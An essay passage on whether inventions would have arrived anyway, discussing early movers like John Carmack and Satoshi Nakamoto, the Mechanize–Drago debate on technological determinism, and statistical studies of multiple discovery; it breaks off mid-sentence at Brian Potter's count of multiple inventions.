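# Would It Have Been Invented Anyway? Inevitability and Early Movers in Computing, Games and AI

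## What it means to say an invention would have happened anyway

Historians, economists and engineers have long disagreed about how much an invention depends on its inventor. Some hold that someone will invent a technology once its parts exist, and that the credit goes to whoever happens to be first. Others point to people who made things years before anyone else would have, or that nobody else would have made at all. The disagreement matters for patents and prizes, and for anyone deciding whether to build a dangerous technology, who will eventually be told that someone else will build it anyway.

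John Carmack, lead programmer of the 1993 game *Doom*, assumes that games like his were coming anyway, and values having made them arrive sooner. He told the journalist David Kushner, in *Masters of Disruption*, that in the early years of his company, id Software, scrolling and then 3D were "just becoming barely possible". (Scrolling means sliding the picture along as the player moves through a world larger than the screen.) He said one could have waited until they were easy, but "bringing the future forward just brings so much value". He talks the same way about his current work on general AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do, and thinks somebody else will probably get there first.

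A person who says that *Doom*, or the telephone, would have happened anyway may mean any of four things.

1. Someone else would have made it eventually. Hunters in the Americas and on the islands of Southeast Asia invented the blowgun separately, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, recounts, down to the padded dart and the odd stance with both hands near the mouth. The two inventions could lie centuries apart and the claim would still hold.

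2. Someone else would have made it soon. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about an object from space on course for Earth, opened within two months of each other in 1998. Take either away and audiences still get their catastrophe that summer.

3. It would have taken the same form. Before J. K. Rowling published *Harry Potter*, Neil Gaiman had written about a dark-haired English boy who learns that he is a wizard and receives an owl, and a 1994 children's book had put the gateway to a magical world on a railway platform. Somebody was likely to write a story of that kind. Nobody else would have written Rowling's.

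4. It would have had the same effects. During the Second World War six isolated teams of physicists worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four teams left it on paper as theory. Two built it into their experiments, and one of those two made the bomb.

The only safe inference among these claims is that an invention that would have come soon would also have come eventually. In *John Carmack*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack suggests that 3D "might have trended differently" without id Software. Flight and driving simulators already drew 3D scenes, but their makers wanted to imitate reality and looked to expensive professional systems, whereas id wanted speed and looked to arcade games. Carmack can therefore consistently hold that 3D would have arrived anyway but might have taken a different form.

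Philosophers of science have had a parallel argument about whether the results of science are inevitable or contingent, meaning that they could have turned out otherwise. Kinzel reports in *State of the field*, a survey of that debate, that the philosopher Ian Hacking once placed himself at 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist). Martin (2013) rejects the scale in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* because people differ over which elements of science could have varied and what those elements depend on, and no single number captures that. The same problem arises with technology, where "moderately inevitabilist" would misdescribe someone who is sure that an invention would have arrived but doubtful about its effects.

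It helps to use "inevitable" only for the weakest claim, that somebody was certain to make the invention eventually, no matter who dropped out. Used this way, the word does not imply that the invention would have come at any particular time.

### History with one thing missing

All four claims are counterfactual, meaning they are about what would have happened without one stated thing, such as one developer's work. Philosophers also use counterfactuals to analyse causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* sets out one version, in which "A is a cause of C" means that C would not have happened without A.

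Anyone who claims that an invention would have happened anyway needs to specify exactly what would have happened. Kelly imagines that Charles Darwin dies on his voyage, and concludes that the world would now celebrate Alfred Russel Wallace as the sole author of natural selection. The historian Peter Bowler, in Kinzel's summary, instead imagines a world without Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He concludes that there would have been no theory of natural selection and that ideas of evolution as progress towards a fixed goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century. Bowler's first conclusion looks too strong, because Wallace already had the theory and his work provoked Darwin into publishing. The second could still be right. A theory can appear on time but fail to win over a profession if the book that made the case for it never appears, and Kelly concedes that nobody else would have brought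 Darwin's arguments or evidence.

It is also hard to decide how much else to change in the imagined world. Kinzel follows the standard rule that it should differ from the real one as little as possible, because otherwise evidence from the real one stops bearing on it. Contingentists break this rule when they defend an alternative science by imagining different institutions, different resources and a whole community working in another direction. Inevitabilists make the opposite mistake of choosing conditions that all but guarantee the same result. In the seventeenth century, Ole Römer made the first calculations of the speed of light and got about 140,000 miles per second, while the modern figure is about 186,000. Hacking calls it close to a tautology to say that Römer would have found the modern value with modern equipment and no mistakes. The equivalent for inventions is to give the imagined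 rivals the same parts, money, interest and skill, and then conclude that they would have made the same thing.

An early mover is the person or organisation that first makes a technology work or first brings it to the public. The date shift is how much later the technology would have arrived without that early mover. Walter Isaacson, Albert Einstein's biographer, estimates that someone else would have come up with relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly quotes this and concludes that the greatest genius can leap ahead "by maybe 10 years", which turns Isaacson's minimum into something like a maximum.

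The size of the shift depends on the early mover's replaceability and the arrival rate. Replaceability is the degree to which somebody else would have done the same work. The arrival rate is the chance per month or year that the rest of the field makes the invention if nobody has yet.

A date shift is also limited by the prerequisite date, the earliest time at which all the parts and knowledge an invention needs exist at a bearable cost. No substitute inventor, however gifted, could have produced the invention before then. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, whom Kelly quotes, reasoned directly from prerequisites to invention: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" It may have been, but the question doesn't address when it would be invented. The economist Jacob Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*,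 objected that this reasoning cannot explain the lag between the necessary knowledge and the invention built on it, or why only some of the useful ideas that the knowledge allows ever appear. He expected costs and benefits to explain most of both.

"Bearable cost" is the imprecise part of the definition, as Carmack's scrolling work shows. The obvious method was to redraw the whole screen at every step, which gave about five frames a second when a playable game needed thirty or sixty. He recalled feeling that PCs had to become five times faster. He then noticed that in most games of the time a small step changed only about a tenth of the picture's tiles, because so much of it was blue sky and repeated brick. Redrawing only the changed tiles made scrolling roughly five times as fast on the machines people already owned. Whether the prerequisites had arrived therefore depended on whether a programmer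 knew the trick.

The wait for a machine five times faster is at most a rough upper limit on Carmack's date shift, because another programmer might have found the trick in the meantime. Carmack says that his techniques were not complicated, but that nobody was using them.

### Inventing alone and copying

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people make independently, and a singleton is one that only one person makes. The independent gap in a multiple is the time between the first person's invention and the same invention by a second person who knew nothing of the first. The copying lag, by contrast, is the time a rival needs to reproduce an invention after learning that it exists or how it works.

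How quickly a competitor copies an invention is weak evidence of how soon someone would have invented it independently, though people often argue that "the competition had one within three months, so it was coming anyway". The competitor already knew that the thing could work, which removes the main reason for not trying. It also knew what a finished version looked like, and could often buy one and take it apart. Without the original, the same company might have needed years, or might never have begun.

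Carmack gives an extreme example from his own work. Once his scrolling method worked, he and his colleague Tom Hall stayed up one night and rebuilt the opening level of a Super Mario game on a PC, with a Nintendo console running beside them for reference. The backgrounds matched nearly pixel for pixel. That one-night copying lag doesn't show that they were close to inventing Mario themselves.

The stakes were higher with nuclear weapons, and the uncertainty was much greater. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from American secrets. In a Hoover Institution essay, a veteran of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos guessed that such information sped up Soviet research "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years". That range is so wide that we can infer little from the four-year gap about how long Soviet physicists would have needed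 on their own.

For a date shift, the independent gap is the better guide, because removing the early mover also removes the thing that everyone copied. It is also the harder of the two gaps to observe, since rivals who were close behind usually copy the invention or give up once they hear of it. Even famous cases of multiple discovery can be doubtful. Three botanists are supposed to have rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity independently in 1900. Kinzel reports that the historian Gregory Radick found that all three had known of Mendel's work at earlier stages of their research, and that the "Mendelian" principles of 1900 matched Mendel's own conclusions only in a piecemeal and distorted way. This casts doubt on whether the botanists worked independently and whether they made the same discovery as Mendel.

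### How narrowly to describe the invention

What counts as the same invention depends on how it is described, and the choice of description can decide whether it seems inevitable before anyone looks at the evidence. Some kind of 3D game was far more certain to appear than a fast, networked shooter for the home PC with texture mapping, which covers each wall with a picture instead of a flat colour. Each added detail reduces the number of other people who might have made the same thing.

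Kevin Kelly, who believes in inevitability more firmly than most, concedes that ideas become less inevitable as they become more specific. He told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, that "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not." Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. He argues that an electric bulb was therefore inevitable, but not the specific design of a tungsten coil in an oval vacuum bulb.

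The inventor Danny Hillis described to Kelly how fewer people remain at each stage of an invention. Perhaps ten thousand people think of using electricity for light. A thousand of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the details, ten get a device to run reliably, and one persuades the world to adopt it. These are round numbers based on Hillis's experience, not counts. Kelly concludes from them that the chance of someone's bulb catching on was 100 per cent, and the chance of it being Edison's was one in 10,000. The second figure treats Edison as a random draw, but he plainly wasn't one, because he had his own electric system to sell. The general pattern is still useful. It implies that the first person to get an invention widely adopted is probably not the first who thought of it, so who counts as "the early mover" depends on which achievement is being described.

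Carmack says that about once a month he still hears from someone who wants to dispute whether *Doom* was a 3D game. Its walls and monsters had three coordinates, but players could not look up, and level designers could not build a pyramid or a bridge over another passage. Depending on the definition, the first 3D game was *Doom*, a much older game, or a later one.

Estimates of how much earlier an invention arrived because of one person or company also depend on how the invention is described. Suppose that without id Software, some 3D game would have reached the home PC six months later, and a fast networked shooter three years later. Someone could then honestly argue that id's effect was six months or three years. We can avoid this ambiguity by first choosing a description with the level of detail that matters for the effect in question. For example, someone asking when homes got electric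 light should describe the power supply and a bulb cheap and durable enough to sell, but not the shape of the glass.

Details that look incidental sometimes last for decades. Carmack remembers C and Pascal as programming languages of about the same age and level of abstraction, both good enough for serious work. C won because of its ties to the Unix operating system. He does not think that outcome was inevitable, and programmers have since had to deal with security faults that Pascal's optional checks would often have caught. This is an example of path dependence, in which an early choice or accident determines which of several workable forms a technology later takes.

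### Three broad views

Opinions fall into three rough camps. The first holds that conditions determine when an invention arrives. Kelly comes close to this view when he writes that, for everyone short of an Einstein, "the inevitable happens on schedule". However, a reviewer in American Scientist (2011) noted that historians of technology would almost unanimously deny his larger thesis that technology has wants of its own. The second camp, which includes Carmack's remark to Kushner, holds that an invention is almost certain to arrive but individuals can change the date. The third holds that even an invention's arrival and form are open. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould taking this view of evolution. He argued that if life's history were rerun, no important and "sufficiently specific" outcome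 would reliably recur. *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, an essay in Nautilus, takes a milder view of science, granting that some discoveries are more likely to emerge than others but asking what Darwin and Wallace would have found without the luck of their travels.

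## Why inventions become possible at a certain time, and why some come late

The case for inevitability starts from the observation that people make inventions by combining things that already exist. A steamboat, for example, is a boat with a steam engine in it. Each invention can then become a part of later ones. Once all the parts of a useful device exist, and enough capable people are looking, someone will put them together, even if the person who would have done it first dies young.

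Millions of people know this idea from the computer game *Civilization*, in which players research one technology to unlock the next on a branching diagram called the "tech tree". Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* repeats the story that the designer, Sid Meier, quickly put the tree together after cursory research and meant to make the real one later. Determinists and their critics disagree about whether there is a real tech tree that is the same for every society.

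The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in *The Superorganic* (1917) that civilisation develops in an order that owes little to individual personalities, and he pointed to the many inventions with more than one inventor. His boldest claim, as Kelly reports it, was that if something had stopped the three botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, six other people would have done so within another year. On this account Mendel, whose work biologists had ignored for 35 years, was too early, because his results answered questions that his colleagues were not yet asking. Doubts about whether the three botanists worked independently weaken the example. Kroeber used "determined" to mean only that an invention can arise once earlier ones have supplied the conditions for it. He did not think that fate had reserved printing for Germany around 1450.

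Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, supported the same view with a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. They argued that an invention needs both mental ability and a suitable stock of existing culture, which supplies its parts. Every large population contains a few exceptionally gifted people, and their share changes little between generations, but the stock of parts does change. When people suddenly start making something that nobody could make a century earlier, new parts are therefore a likelier explanation than new geniuses. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. They also held that nobody can know an invention in advance, which makes it hard to use their theory to predict when one will appear. Later scholars have disputed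 how much their list proves.

Kelly is less cautious. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an early version of his chapter on convergence, he writes that the next step will emerge "as if on cue" when the supporting technology is ready. He also doubts that societies can skip steps. Mobile phones seemed to let poor countries do without landlines, but he found copper lines spreading alongside the phones in China, India, Brazil and Africa, because new users soon wanted faster connections. That example is weaker now, because the number of fixed telephone lines in the world has fallen since the mid-2000s and most Africans who go online do so by mobile. They skipped the landline, though they still needed electricity and factories somewhere to make the equipment.

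The boldest recent version of this argument covers the order, form and speed of invention as well as its eventual arrival. It comes from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that the tech tree is "discovered, not forged", and that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They add that invention "follows quickly" once the prerequisites exist, and give the language model GPT-4 as an example.

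Luke Drago answers them claim by claim in *Technocalvinism*. Drago, who co-founded an AI company with the opposite aim of keeping people in work, accepts that existing technology limits what can come next. Nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution. But he thinks people at a given level of technology still choose what to make first, since "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." This is a good reply to the claim about order, but a weaker one to the claim that inventions eventually arrive, because a society that starts with shields may still build the arrows later.

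The two sides also argue about eyes. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, which Barnett and his colleagues take as a sign that a problem tends to have one best solution. Drago replies that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Insects would have been a better example, because their compound eyes, made of many small lenses, are a different design that has worked for hundreds of millions of years.

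### What isolated civilisations had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital in 1519, the peoples of Mexico and Spain had been developing separately for over 10,000 years. Barnett and his colleagues list what they had in common, including irrigated farming, street grids around central squares, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The economist Samuel Bowles is also struck by the resemblance. Cortés wrote home about lords, peasants and poor people who begged from the rich as they did in Spain. The resemblance is impressive, but much of it is in how people organised themselves, which is little evidence of whether they would invent the same devices.

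Kelly tried to measure convergence in devices and techniques. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical sequences. Adding the Americas, where people also invented 22 of them, lowered it to 0.85. Some of the similarity arises because one innovation requires another, as an axe requires a blade. Kelly finds it harder to explain why rock art came before sewing and pottery before metalwork. Pottery may have had to come first because people learned to reach high temperatures by using kilns.

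These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Troeng's catalogue contains only innovations that all three Old World regions made, so it leaves out anything that one of them never invented. Thirty-one of the 53 have no separate American origin, though the first settlers may have brought some of them to the Americas. A correlation of order also ignores dates, so it would be 1 even if one continent made each innovation five thousand years after another.

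Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and his colleagues list among the things that different civilisations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not build carts, even though the Maya laid raised limestone roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

Some historians explain this by the lack of animals fit to pull a cart. Drago rejects the explanation because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows themselves, and because the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart but which they used only as pack animals. The llamas don't support his argument, because they lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from Mexico and its neighbours, where the wheeled toys come from. People can combine parts only where they have all of them, and neither society had both the animal and the wheel.

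The wheelbarrow is a better argument, but it seems to have been harder to think of than it looks. People in Eurasia had carts by about 3500 BCE, and the first clear evidence of wheelbarrows comes from China more than three thousand years later. If societies full of carts took that long, it is not surprising that a society with only wheeled toys never invented one. A determinist can therefore reasonably keep the theory by counting draught animals among the prerequisites of the cart. The wheelbarrow is harder to reconcile with the claim that an invention quickly follows once its parts exist, because its parts were available for thousands of years in places where people moved heavy loads every day.

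Drago adds examples of inventions that people made and then lost. In the second century BCE, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until the fourteenth century. Builders went even longer without the recipe for Roman concrete. A prerequisite that exists in one century may therefore be missing in the next. Complex gearing and durable concrete both returned, which fits the claim that inventions eventually arrive, but only after more than a thousand years.

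Drago expects this defence. He calls the theory unfalsifiable because someone can always reply that we have not waited long enough, so no evidence could ever count against it. He is right about the claim that somebody will eventually make a thing, at least if the thing is possible and people might want it. The claim may still be true, but being unfalsifiable makes it nearly useless to anyone deciding what to build this decade. Its defenders can make it testable by adding a time limit, and Barnett and his colleagues add a loose one when they say that invention follows quickly.

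### How competition selects technologies

Barnett and his colleagues accept that societies can hold back some technologies. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources could largely replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The researchers expect that attempts to block a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

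Drago thinks this makes the theory circular. If people never develop a technology, the theory's defenders can say it must not have been decisive. This objection is strong when people judge a technology's importance only in hindsight. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because physicists and governments saw the importance of a bomb before anyone had built one.

He also argues that societies have often changed the order of development on purpose. Subsidies sustained solar and wind power while they could not compete on price, and the American government put people on the Moon when private buyers would not have paid for it. These examples are convincing evidence that governments can change when a technology arrives. A prerequisite date depends on bearable cost, so a government willing to pay far more than private buyers can bring that date forward. But the examples do not show that a society could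 have refused solar power for ever.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how economic and military competition could make a technology hard to refuse even if nobody wanted it. Societies adopt different tools and institutions for many reasons. Those whose choices make them richer or better armed conquer or outgrow their neighbours, which copy them or disappear. Eventually most surviving societies have the advantageous technology, including those whose members would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe called this military-economic adaptationism. He thought it showed most clearly over long periods and across whole societies, which leaves room for people to shape the details of a technology on a smaller scale.

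This kind of competition acts on technologies that already exist, so it explains the spread of guns much better than the timing of their invention. It also requires rivals who can reach each other. Mesoamericans could do without carts for centuries partly because no neighbour had them either.

A more sympathetic critic of Mechanize accepts much of this. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist argues that the way people produce things strongly shapes their societies. Rice needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. Societies that farm with hoes value physical strength less than those that plough, and tend to be less patriarchal. But the critic disputes the metaphor used by Barnett and his colleagues, who compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. The critic points out that much of the world's water sits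 higher up, in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still exist despite the incentives of modern life.

The Amish are a special case because the United States defends them against the sort of conquest that Dafoe's mechanism relies on. A small country with hostile neighbours could not count on the same protection. The critic's other example is stronger, and it gives even someone who is sure of an outcome a reason to care how it comes about. On this view, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule because the empire cost too much to run. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

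The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to a different assumption, that humanity will always coordinate as badly as it does now. If it learned to act on shared intentions, he argues, it could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Such coordination would weaken the competition in Dafoe's account. It may never happen, particularly between military rivals, but anyone who argues that the future is fixed has to show that it won't.

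### Inventions that came late

Even with competition, the first working version can come quickly or take decades. Discoveries made with the telescope and the microscope varied in the same way. Astronomers saw the moons of Jupiter within about a year of getting telescopes. Seeing microbes took about seventy years, from the first compound microscopes around 1600 to Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's observations in the 1670s. Kelly overstates the wait as 200 years and attributes it to nobody expecting germs. Leeuwenhoek also had unusually good lenses, so expectations were only part of the reason.

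Bitcoin is a better test, because its parts have clear publication dates. It is a digital currency whose accounts are kept by many computers rather than a bank. The computers hold copies of one public list of payments, and they need to agree on the order of those payments so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. They group payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of guessing. The winner adds the next block and receives new coins. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, and if two versions of the list exist, the computers accept the one that took more computing work to produce. To change an old payment, a cheat would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the other computers as they add new blocks.

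A person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design for Bitcoin in October 2008 and released the software in January 2009. Almost all of the ideas in the design were old.

| Part | Its use in Bitcoin | Date | Years before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key signatures | Prove that a coin's owner ordered a payment | 1978 | 30 |
| Hash trees (Ralph Merkle) | Reduce many payments to one short fingerprint | 1979 | 29 |
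| Linked timestamps (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta) | Fix the order of records | 1991 | 17 |
| Proof of work (Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor) | Makes an action cost computing time | 1992 | 16 |
| Hashcash (Adam Back) | Supplies a simple puzzle of that kind | 1997 | 11 |
| b-money (Wei Dai) | Sketches a currency that users create by computation | 1998 | 10 |
| Gnutella | Links home computers without a central server | 2000 | 8 |
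| SHA-256 | Computes the fingerprints | 2001 | 7 |

The newest part dates from 2001, which gives a delay of seven years, the shortest defensible figure. SHA-1, an older fingerprint function available in 1995, would have worked in place of SHA-256 at the time. Without SHA-256 on the list, the newest part dates from 2000 and the delay is eight years. If an older way of passing messages between computers could also have replaced Gnutella, the delay is ten years.

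The cost of storage does not explain the wait either. Nakamoto's paper puts the storage needed for the bare chain of blocks at 80 bytes every ten minutes, or about 4.2 megabytes a year. The payments take more room, but a new network has few of them, and an ordinary home computer in 2001 had a disk of many gigabytes.

The date when an invention's prerequisites were complete has to leave out the inventor's own insight in putting the parts together. Otherwise every invention arrives the moment its prerequisites are complete, and the theory of prompt arrival no longer explains anything about timing. Nakamoto's idea of using accumulated work to determine which list counts is therefore part of the invention, though a defender of the theory could call it a missing prerequisite. The idea was a real advance, since Dai's first version of b-money had relied on a perfect broadcast channel, which Dai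 admitted was impractical.

*Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, attributes much of Bitcoin's delay to cryptographers' taste. They liked elegant systems with mathematical guarantees, whereas Bitcoin uses up computing power and guarantees only that cheating will be expensive. Nick Szabo, who had designed a similar currency, wrote the same year that nearly everyone who heard the general idea thought it was a bad one. He knew of only three people before Nakamoto, including himself, who had liked it enough to pursue it seriously. The failure of several digital-money companies in the 1990s had also discouraged people. The banking collapse of autumn 2008 does not explain the start of work on Bitcoin, because Nakamoto told a mailing list that November that the coding had taken a year and a half.

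Szabo's account suggests that the theory's weakest assumption is that enough people are looking. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts allow 161,700 combinations of three, and a thousand allow about 166 million. Most of these are worthless, and nobody can try them all. A good combination can go unnoticed for years if it looks unpromising to the few people who understand its parts.

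If the field's chance of inventing Bitcoin had been 50 per cent in each year after 2001, the probability of seven years without success would have been 1 in 128. With a 10 per cent chance each year, it would have been about 48 per cent. A seven-year wait is therefore unsurprising if only a handful of people were trying, since the yearly chance would have been low. The wait is weak evidence of how late inventions usually are, because writers choose Bitcoin as an example for its lateness.

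Delays like this one are consistent with the claim that an invention would have arrived eventually, since somebody else might have built such a currency in 2012 or 2030. But they show that inventions don't always follow quickly once the parts exist, so it is risky to assume that a rival must be close behind just because all the parts are available.

A long delay before an invention also doesn't show how much time the inventor saved. Others had failed to make Bitcoin for years before 2008, but how much sooner it arrived because of Nakamoto depends on how much longer they would have kept failing.

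## How often someone else is making the same discovery

If inventions follow from their conditions, as Kroeber believed, people working separately should often arrive at the same one. The traditional evidence that they do is a list of cases, such as Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148. Some of the best examples came soon after a new instrument became available. Goforth recounts in *The theory of multiples* that at least four astronomers independently discovered sunspots in 1610 and 1611, soon after the first telescopes appeared. The sociologist Robert Merton published a longer list in 1961, with more than 260 cases. He added that scholars had been independently noticing the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

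Merton concluded that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, are the normal case and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought many discoveries have only one discoverer because rivals read about the discovery and gave up their own work. He may have been right, but a list of multiples can't establish this because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. A list of 260 multiples would be strong evidence if science had produced 300 discoveries in all, but almost no evidence if it had produced a million.

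### What chance alone would produce

Even a complete list would not show that the discoveries on it were inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that chance could produce a list much like Merton's, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the argument from 1979 onwards.

If a great many scientists each have a tiny chance of making any particular discovery, and nobody's success affects anyone else's, the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. When the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is μ, the probability that exactly k people make a given one is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. If μ is 1, about 368 of every 1,000 possible discoveries are made by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four.

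Merton's list had 179 discoveries with two independent discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. These counts closely match the model's, which is a problem for the view that multiple discovery proves inevitability, because in the model hundreds of discoveries are made more than once while a third of possible discoveries are never made.

The same formula gives a rough test of inevitability. If each discovery had a 99 per cent chance of being made by someone, μ would be about 4.6, and discoveries with three discoverers would outnumber those with two by about three to two. On Merton's list, discoveries with two discoverers outnumber those with three by more than three to one.

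The test is rough because the model assumes that scientists ignore each other's results. Real scientists stop when they read that someone else has finished, so a discovery with two recorded discoverers may have had five people working towards it. The model also gives every discovery the same chance, which can't be right. Chance is enough to explain the proportions on the list, but several people could still have been close behind on many of the discoveries.

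### Counting duplicates in whole fields

To measure how often people independently make the same discovery, researchers have to start with all the work in a field and count the duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*

In the spring of 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them, which scientists now call getting scooped. Sixty-three per cent said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent more than once. When Hagstrom asked about their current research, only 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes that they were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles this to get a chance of about 2.5 per cent per project. That is consistent with the career figure, because a scientist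 who works on 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of being scooped, has about a 64 per cent chance of being scooped at least once.

Hagstrom had to rely on scientists to judge whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals often require researchers to submit each finished structure to a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same or a closely related protein without either having read the other's paper. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins.

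Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine, where a new word often means an author has borrowed an idea from another field. From 2007 to 2011, authors introduced 3,488 new words that later papers used. In 197 cases, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. In some of those cases, a single author had published twice, so Clancy thinks the true figure could be 2 to 3 per cent.

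Two other counts give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard searched for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets, a sign that they report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, or one for about every 2,700 papers. His method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite them together. Most papers may not meet those conditions, so the pairs are useful for studying simultaneous discoveries but not for estimating how common they are.

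The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from the period and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent, even counting every case as a true multiple. This is probably far below the share of inventors who had a rival working on the same invention. An interference required both inventors to apply and an examiner to notice the overlap, and a company that learned a rival had invented first might never have applied.

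### If the discoverer had given up

These surveys measure how often two people work on the same thing at once, but to estimate replaceability, we need to know what happens to an idea if the only person working on it stops.

By Clancy's rough estimate, an idea that a researcher abandons is more likely than not to stay unfound for two decades. The estimate assumes that the project would have taken a year, and that somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the same result in that year and in every later one. The probability that nobody publishes it is then 97 to 98 per cent in any one year, which compounds to 54 to 67 per cent over 20 years. If the project would have taken two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the 20-year range rises to 74 to 82 per cent.

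The calculation depends on two weak assumptions, as Clancy recognises. The first is that the arrival rate stays constant. An abandoned idea may become easier to find as people learn more about related topics, or harder as the field moves on to other problems. Researchers can rarely observe which happens, because potential rediscoverers usually hear of the original first.

Patents offer a partial way around this, because inventors often don't know what others have already filed. In 2000 the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues found that the change reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work they could not have known about.

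Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million American patents and found that examiners later used about 14 per cent of them to reject somebody else's application as not new. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. After allowing for these cases, Clancy estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on the figure because it leaves out everyone who searched the records and gave up, and it includes people who copied an invention and failed to disguise it.

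Clancy also assumes that all ideas are equally likely to be rediscovered, and this assumption matters more. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a 1 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery, and the tenth has a 15 per cent chance. The average is 2.4 per cent, within the range of the surveys. After 20 years, 82 per cent of the ordinary ideas would still be undiscovered, compared with only 4 per cent of the popular ones. Using an average rate therefore overstates the typical idea's chance of rediscovery and greatly exaggerates how much depends on the discoverer of a popular one.

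### Why important ideas have more discoverers

Important ideas seem to attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. The more promising a protein looked, the more teams worked on it. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that more than one team solved also received more citations over the next five years (26 versus 17), but that comparison is less convincing because a race between teams may draw attention to the result.

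Other evidence also suggests that important work is more likely to be duplicated. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written. Patent examiners were also more likely to reject a later application because of an earlier patent if the earlier one was valuable, judged by its citations or by whether its owner kept paying to renew it.

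Clancy suggests 10 per cent a year as a possible rate for important ideas. Nobody has measured the rate, so the figure is an illustration, but it gives a very different result from the one for ordinary papers.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds the idea | Where the figure comes from | Chance that it stays unfound for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clancy's low case | 98% |
| 0.8% | Clancy's estimate from rejected patent applications | 85% |
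| 2% | Lower end of the academic surveys | 67% |
| 3% | Upper end of the academic surveys | 54% |
| 10% | Clancy's illustration for an important idea | 12% |

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, made a count of important inventions alone. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which aims to include only those with a profound and lasting effect, and kept the ones from 1800 to 1970. This left about 190, and he looked for other inventors of each. He counted three kinds of parallel work:

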